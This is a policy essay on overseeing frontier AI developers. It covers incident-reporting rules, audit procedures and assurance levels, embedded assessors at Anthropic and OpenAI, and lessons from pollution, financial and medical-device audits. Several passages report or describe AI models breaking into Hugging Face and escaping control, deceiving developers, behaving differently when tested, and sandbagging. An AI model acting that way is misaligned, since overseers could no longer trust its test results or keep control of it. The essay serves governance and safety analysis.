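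The state definitions of a critical safety incident leave out many of the events regulators could learn most from. Illinois counts the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury, according to Latham & Watkins, and California's SB 53 has the same condition. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. Both states also cover models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

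The FRONTIER Act drops the condition about injury. Stolen weights or a loss of control would be enough to require a report, although the bill does not define "loss of control". An escape during a test would probably qualify, because the bill exempts planned tests only from its clause on deception. In the Hugging Face case, the victim reported the break-in first, and OpenAI explained its part five days later. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of a model.

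The report could be very short. The bill requires the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and leaves further details to later regulations. The Under Secretary must review each report but gets no power to subpoena documents or question engineers. But after an incident at a very large developer, the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment by the IVO, which has a right to unredacted records and access to staff. That could produce a real investigation, though by a private firm that the developer retains. For smaller developers, the Under Secretary would have little information beyond what the company chose to write.

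Aviation separates reporting from investigation. Pilots can report near misses in confidence to a NASA-run system, and those who report promptly usually escape penalties for unintentional mistakes. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends its own investigators. They can examine the wreckage and subpoena records, so they don't have to rely on the airline's account. The NTSB publishes its findings, but it cannot fine an airline or ground a fleet.

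The United States briefly tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, brought together government officials and private experts to study major breaches. In a 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and criticised the company's security culture. The board had no subpoena powers and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. It existed only under an executive order, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

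So an investigating body can work on software failures, but it needs a basis in law to outlast a change of government. The FRONTIER Act would put the Under Secretary's office in statute, so a memo could not abolish it, though a hostile administration could still leave the post empty. A board with its own investigators would cost more and would alarm developers, who might report less if they expected subpoenas. Aviation authorities addressed this problem by offering leniency for prompt reports of minor events and reserving full investigations for serious ones. No American frontier AI law or bill has yet combined leniency for minor events with full investigations of serious ones.

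The public would learn even less than the government. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report on incidents, aggregated and without company names. Another developer could read that three companies had lost control of a model, but not which safeguard had failed.

### How the federal bill has changed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would have established CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The July bill does not mention CAISI and gives the work to the new Under Secretary.

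Most other changes made the duties heavier. The sponsors cut the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, added the spending tests and created the emergency power. They also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, which is hard to understand in a bill that invites the public to report incidents in confidence. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this omission and to the bill's preemption of state law.

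Preemption had been the most disputed part of the June draft. Roll Call reported that it would have displaced, among other state laws, a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

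The July version is narrower, preempting only state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting that concern catastrophic risk. It leaves states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. But its preemption has no expiry date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The bill's own wording is less clear, because it bars states from imposing "new" obligations, and a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they are not among the rules the bill lists.

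If Congress passed the bill, one federal law would replace the central duties of three state laws instead of adding to them. Developers would face stricter duties than in any state, and state attorneys general who opted in could still sue under the federal Act. But the bill has no clause tying its preemption of state law to its disclosure duties, so a court might strike down those duties as compelled speech and leave the preemption in place. Developers would then have no disclosure duties at either level. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that ends the preemption if the disclosure duties are struck down.

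Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how much authority the states should give up. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues for the July bill. On 16 September, a coalition that included ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory independent audits, standards set by government, and a federal floor that would leave states free to go further. The July bill meets much of the request for audits but does not leave states free to go further.

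### Where the bills stand

Congress considered many AI bills before the June draft but enacted few of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act has not been enacted so far either, and BillTrack50's August record lists referral to committee as its last action. In September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act on AI immediately, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

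Two months later, on 19 November, Trahan published a section-by-section summary of an updated version of the bill and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reports. The full text is needed to judge whether the update fixes the July bill's main defects, because the effects of the emergency power and the preemption clause depend on a few words in each.

On the same day, Beyer released an outline for a second bill, the SAFE AI Act, with the Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill is at an earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act, which already has a version before a committee. Two bipartisan proposals could divide support in the House, but Beyer and Trahan have already worked together on the September appeal, and their groups may well combine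 the texts.

Neither group has much time left in the present Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

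## What an audit of a frontier AI developer involves

Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, but auditors have no agreed procedure for them yet. Brundage and colleagues found no set of audit criteria for frontier AI that is both detailed and widely accepted, so they proposed a procedure. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside examiners work in their offices, on terms that match only some parts of that proposal.

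### Evaluations, compliance audits and audits of a whole company

Suppose again that a developer says its newest model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon.

In a model evaluation, outside biologists might ask the model virology questions through its API, the interface other software uses to access it, and report how well it answers. OpenAI organises much of its external testing this way. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to test areas such as laboratory planning and deception. Such tests don't show whether the company would hold back a model that failed.

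A compliance audit, the type Illinois will require, compares a developer's conduct with written rules. If the developer's safety framework commits it to a laboratory trial before release, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the trial and acted on the result.

An audit of the whole organisation examines whether the company's practices together keep the risk down. Brundage and colleagues prefer it because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. For example, the auditor may have examined the best-behaved of a dozen versions of the model. The company may later relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool, which changes what users can do without changing the model itself. Thieves could also copy the weights from a poorly guarded research server and run the model without the filters that protect the public product. So the auditor examines the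 company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

METR tried a limited version of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

### The audit step by step

The auditor and the developer start by turning a broad claim, such as "cannot help an amateur", into checkable statements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this step for a harder question, whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Apollo divided the question into four: whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

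Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, and suggest recording the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the company could pick tests it expects to pass, or either side could change the pass mark afterwards.

Next, the auditor and the company agree in a contract on what the auditor may examine, how to store it and who settles disputes. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

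The auditor then tests the model. For the biological claim, the auditor runs tests with the filters on to see what an ordinary customer could get, and with them off to see what someone who stole the model could get. The company should not keep the auditor's questions or train on them without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive text among the questions to help detect later whether a model was trained on them.

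Records and interviews show how the company behaves when nobody is testing it. The records include incident reports, meeting notes and release decisions, and staff can explain what they leave out. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

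The auditor has to judge separately whether the company's conclusion is true and whether its evidence supports it. METR (2026) first found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, then updated the review in expectation of changes to the report. In its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

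The auditor's report should state what the audit covered, what it left out and why, how much assurance it gives, and the reasoning behind its conclusions. The company may correct factual errors in a draft. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, should get the full text, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

Finally, the auditor decides when the finding will expire. The finding should apply only to a stated model version, set of safeguards and way of giving users access. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing the company again after a major release or incident, and using software to monitor whatever changes daily. If an important condition stops holding, the finding should lapse until someone reviews it, but nobody has agreed how big a change must be to make a finding lapse.

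### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues set out their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) roughly as follows.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
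| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems and some of their internal workings; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not trying to deceive |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training runs and safety decisions, many of them as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
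| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but a company determined to lie could probably deceive them. The two higher levels are designed to catch lying too. The fourth level borrows from arms control, where inspectors assume the other side may cheat. Brundage and colleagues think audits at this level could one day verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

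They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

They call AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. To confirm that a company has no secret training runs, an auditor has to account for how its chips have been used, and nobody can yet do that well. AAL-4 also needs hardware that can prove what it has run, and record-keeping software with a mathematical proof of correctness. AAL-3 faces organisational obstacles too, because it requires several accredited auditors who stay for years and are paid by someone other than the developer.

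In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Those dates now look optimistic because most of the outside assessments OpenAI announced in November are still narrower than AAL-2.

### The biological claim at levels 1 and 2

Suppose the developer backs its biological claim with a laboratory trial in which novices who used the model did no better than novices without it.

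At level 1, a small team tests the model through its API for three weeks. The model answers many expert questions correctly with its filters off but refuses nearly all of them with the filters on, and the team's attempts to get round the filters fail. The team also reads the company's summary of the laboratory trial and interviews the person in charge of biological safety. It then reports that in three weeks it found no way to get substantial help from this version of the model with its filters on.

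That is useful, but the team must still take the company's word for much of the claim. It does not know whether the trial went as the summary describes, whether the company sells this exact version, or whether some customers get a version without filters.

At level 2, the team stays for months and checks the company's account against direct evidence. It repeats some of the company's tests and reads the trial's original records. It might discover that the company ran two trials and published the more favourable one, or that the novices used an older, weaker model. It can compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that customers are using the model it tested. It can also read the record of the release decision and ask several employees separately whether anyone objected.

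The team could now report that it had reproduced the main results and that the company had followed its own release rule. It could still miss an unfiltered version in a part of the company it had not sampled, or a trial that managers had hidden.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They have carried out the pledge in different ways.

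Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive material. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and narrower rights to publish.

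The terms of METR's November review allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could say publicly whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

That right matters because a public report can mislead without containing anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private report's main indicators. A reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

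OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

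Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, can use a few models and see their raw reasoning, along with selected tests and safety documents. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

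Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo told readers OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

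METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz reasonably says this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's advice may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders little assurance because it is mainly for OpenAI.

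In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

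The limits on interviews and messages are serious because an assessor who sees formal documents but cannot read everyday messages or talk freely to staff will struggle to find out whether the company follows its written procedures. Checking this is much of the difference between AAL-2 and AAL-1. OpenAI's terms give assessors some AAL-2 documents but leave them as dependent on the company as at AAL-1. Even so, outsiders with deep access have found weaknesses that companies had missed, including several in the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents (METR lists these reviews).

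### Models that recognise tests, and other technical limits

Deep access does not help much if the tests are poor. One problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, acting safely for the auditor and less safely for a customer. Apollo says its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score on the biological questions could then reflect either a lack of knowledge or sandbagging.

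Auditors can make their tests look more like ordinary use, or search records of what the model did when nobody was testing it. They can also read the model's reasoning, examine its internal workings, or train it further to see whether a hidden ability appears. None of these methods is conclusive. Rare behaviour may be missing from the records. A model's reasoning may not reveal an attempt to evade control, and Apollo is at OpenAI partly to find out whether it would.

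Testing can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking finished models could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound because an auditor who arrives just before release cannot catch an agent that escaped months earlier.

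Results also go out of date while the auditor is still writing them up. METR published its judgment of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later. Thorough audits take longer, so an auditor may end up with higher assurance about an old model while knowing little about the current one. Continuous monitoring is supposed to solve this, but it needs tools and agreed triggers that mostly do not exist yet.

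The hardest limit on audits is that nobody knows how to measure some of the risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She says that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught the model to do well on them.

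Cotra's objection is strongest for loss of control, because testers can at least run imperfect laboratory trials for biological weapons. The assurance levels do not solve the problem, because they mostly grade access and effort. A level 2 auditor could be confident that a company ran and passed all its tests for loss of control, even if those tests measured almost nothing important. Readers would need to know how good the tests were as well as the level of the audit.

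### Security and secrecy

Developers have security, commercial and legal reasons to limit what auditors see. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An auditor who works for several developers might carry secrets from one to another, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some information.

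Auditors can be targets too. In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up charges. In the second, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

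The simplest precaution is to have auditors work at the developer's premises on its equipment, so that sensitive files never leave. Companies planning a merger do something similar with "clean teams", who see confidential data but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. A developer can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. More ambitious systems let an auditor test a model inside protected hardware, which prevents the auditor from copying the model and the developer from seeing the auditor's questions. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

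Having auditors work on site addresses much of the concern about theft, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already do this. Some risk remains because every extra person with access is another possible source of leaks. But Anthropic faces the same dangers as OpenAI and has still promised METR access close to an employee's, so security alone probably does not explain OpenAI's tighter limits.

How much to keep secret from the public is harder to settle. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details should stay confidential and that trustworthy auditors can report conclusions on the public's behalf. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from private judgments, because other researchers need to see the evidence. Both are partly right. A developer has good reason to withhold instructions for defeating its biological filters, but much less reason to withhold how often the filters failed.

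Redacting specific details is therefore easier to defend than OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act. But the public will learn nothing from Transluce about models OpenAI has not yet released, even when a finding contains no technical secrets.

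## Who checks the auditors, and who pays them

OpenAI chose the four outside groups that are now examining it, and it will decide whether to invite them back. Most audit markets work similarly. The company picks and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. An auditor who reports a serious fault may therefore lose a client, while one known for leniency may gain several.

The hope of being rehired can bias even an honest auditor. Suppose the novices in a developer's laboratory trial did slightly better with the model than without it. An auditor who hopes to return next year has a reason to decide that this doesn't count as "substantial" help. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor can still hope for repeat business.

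In AI auditing, access to models matters as much as money. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, which may pressure them to soften or withhold findings. Even a charity that takes no fee from a developer could lose that access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The other rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the required measurements cost about 40,000 rupees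 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not measuring anything.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old ones.

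Under the new rules the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

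Near the end, the technicians also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust in chimney gas, auditors reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the technicians found that 59 percent were. The auditors placed 73 percent in a narrow band just below the limit, where the technicians found only 19 percent. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

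The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, though capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Accurate audits changed what plants did only where a serious penalty was likely. The whole reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where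 the excess was small.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they could not say which part produced the results. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also warn that the technicians might collude with the auditors over a longer period. In the first year, more than a quarter of the plants filed no audit under either system, and some said that the rules did not apply to them.

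Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 but didn't put them into effect until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of this kind. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports that under the reforms software assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee. The national environmental audit rules India adopted in August 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. So governments can take the choice of auditor away from companies.

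Some of this would carry over to AI. A second team with the same access could rerun an auditor's virology questions on the same version of a model, much as the technicians remeasured the smoke. But a reviewer can't remeasure an auditor's opinion of how a company decided to release a model, and can only ask whether the evidence supports that opinion.

### Enron and the auditors' overseer

In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron had hidden large debts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. The next year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* notes that before that, the profession had regulated itself for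 more than 50 years. The board now inspects audit firms every year or every three years, depending on how many public clients a firm has.

Congress also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined to require it.

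The inspections seem to have made company accounts more credible. Because oversight reached companies at different times, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) could compare them in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*. They found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once the new regime covered its auditor. This is good evidence that investors trusted the numbers more, but only indirect evidence that the numbers were more accurate. Twenty years on, inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they seek out risky ones.

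Auditors have also cheated the inspectors. Former PCAOB employees helped staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for this. Surprise inspections work only if auditors don't know which audits will be checked, and that is hard to keep secret when inspectors and auditors regularly hire each other's staff.

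The PCAOB, which oversees auditors, is itself under the control of the SEC, which appoints its members and can remove them. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that an attempt in Congress to abolish the board failed.

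Fees on public companies and brokers fund most of the PCAOB's work, so it does not have to ask Congress for money each year. But the SEC must approve its budget, and it cut the 2026 budget by $37.6 million from the year before, to $362.1 million (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*). The PCAOB has approved a further cut, to $350 million, for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that requires the largest audit firms to have an outside expert assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

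Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* that audits by the six largest firms did better in the latest inspections. Future results will be harder to compare because the PCAOB's new chair plans to overhaul the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

### Breast implants and notified bodies

The EU relies on private checkers called notified bodies for medical devices and some other risky products. A national government designates each one, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it. For years the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after about 300,000 women worldwide had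 received PIP implants.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make surprise visits or test devices themselves, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland had been auditing the management system of the implant maker PIP, which could keep that system's records in order while selling substandard implants.

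Manufacturers could also shop around for a notified body, since approval from any one of them let them sell a device throughout the EU. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with a dangerous design and found a notified body willing to help it towards approval.

The EU tightened the rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and teams of national and EU experts assess the bodies themselves. But the higher standard reduced the supply of auditors, and too few notified bodies qualified in time to recertify all the devices on the market. In 2023 the EU postponed its 2024 deadline to 2027 or 2028, depending on the device.

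### Early audit mandates for algorithms

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Once a year an independent auditor must compare how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 20 of every 100 men and 12 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. The employer must publish a summary but does not have to reach any particular ratio.

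For a 2024 study called *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. The study's title refers to the problem this creates for outsiders, who cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is exempt.

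The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the department responsible for policing the audits had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, so the department's own work had needed checking too.

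Frontier AI laws are less exposed to this problem because only a handful of companies meet the thresholds, and most of them are well known.

The EU's Digital Services Act has had better results. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit each year that covers, among other things, how their algorithms recommend content. The platform chooses the auditor, but the auditor may not serve for more than ten years or take a fee that depends on the result. The first reports appeared in late 2024, most of them from large accounting firms. Many gave a negative overall opinion, which the rules require if the platform fails to meet one of the audited duties.

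Auditors will therefore sometimes publicly criticise a client they depend on for money. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, and the big accounting firms also have many other clients. The audits were less informative about the Act's vaguest duty, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections. The law does not define an adequate assessment, so auditors relied partly on benchmarks the platforms had proposed. Some also gave no conclusion on matters the European Commission was already investigating. Frontier AI audits would have the same problem, because they too would mostly cover risks that have no agreed measure.

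### Five designs for frontier AI

Governments could oversee frontier AI evaluators in several ways, and could combine some of them.

| Design | Who pays the evaluator | Who can dismiss whom | How it could sink to a low standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | The developer | The developer can switch evaluators; the accrediting body can withdraw a credential | The accrediting body checks qualifications and paperwork but not the audits |
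| PCAOB-style overseer | The developer; a levy funds the overseer | The developer can switch auditors; the overseer can bar an auditor; the government can replace the overseer's leaders | A hostile government cuts the overseer's budget or softens its inspections |
| Licensed, competing verifiers (IVOs) | The developer | The developer can switch verifiers; the government can revoke a licence | Verifiers win clients by being lenient |
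| Assignment by government | Developers, through a fixed fee or levy | Only the assigning body can remove an evaluator | The body sets fees too low or admits weak evaluators |
| Direct government evaluation | Taxpayers or a levy | The government can dismiss its testers; the developer cannot | The office lacks staff, or politicians suppress its findings |

Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with a basic tier and specialist endorsements, for example in biosecurity. This would keep out incompetent auditors but do little about the conflict of interest. The auditors who invented readings in Gujarat were all certified, and a government had designated the firm that certified PIP.

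Brundage and colleagues also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish those who do it badly. Inspections might include having a second team repeat an audit. As a private body, it could pay more than a government office and so compete with developers for staff. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could capture it. Events at the PCAOB since 2025 show why that would help. But Congress seems very unlikely to agree while American politicians treat AI as a race against foreign rivals.

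The IVO model relies more on competition. The government decides how much risk is acceptable, and licensed verifiers compete to find better ways to check whether developers stay within that limit. In one version, companies volunteer for certification and get some legal protection in return. SB 813, a California bill to set this up, stalled in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. The federal FRONTIER Act would require verification for the largest developers.

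Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the idea, defends it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that it would not be enough for Congress to fund CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests do not exist yet. Investors spend tens of billions of dollars on building AI and very little on checking it, and she thinks a market for verification would draw money and talent into the research needed to develop those tests.

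Hadfield may well be right about the money, but verifiers could also compete by being lenient. Her safeguard is that the government sets the acceptable level of risk, so a verifier cannot sell a lower standard. That would be enough if everybody measured risk the same way, but measurement is still so poor that a verifier can apply the official limit and help its client by choosing tests that are easy to pass. European notified bodies all applied the same law, and manufacturers still found lenient ones.

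The market would also be tiny. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A verifier that divided its work equally among those five, with no other clients, would get 20 percent of its fees from each. It could get below the limit by taking on other work, but for some years it could not easily risk angering a frontier developer.

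Of the five designs, only assignment by a public body is supported by a randomised experiment. It would not cost developers much. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that five AAL-2 audits and a repeat of one would cost at least $6 million a year. They do not endorse any way of paying auditors, because the evidence is so limited, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI were still choosing their own assessors.

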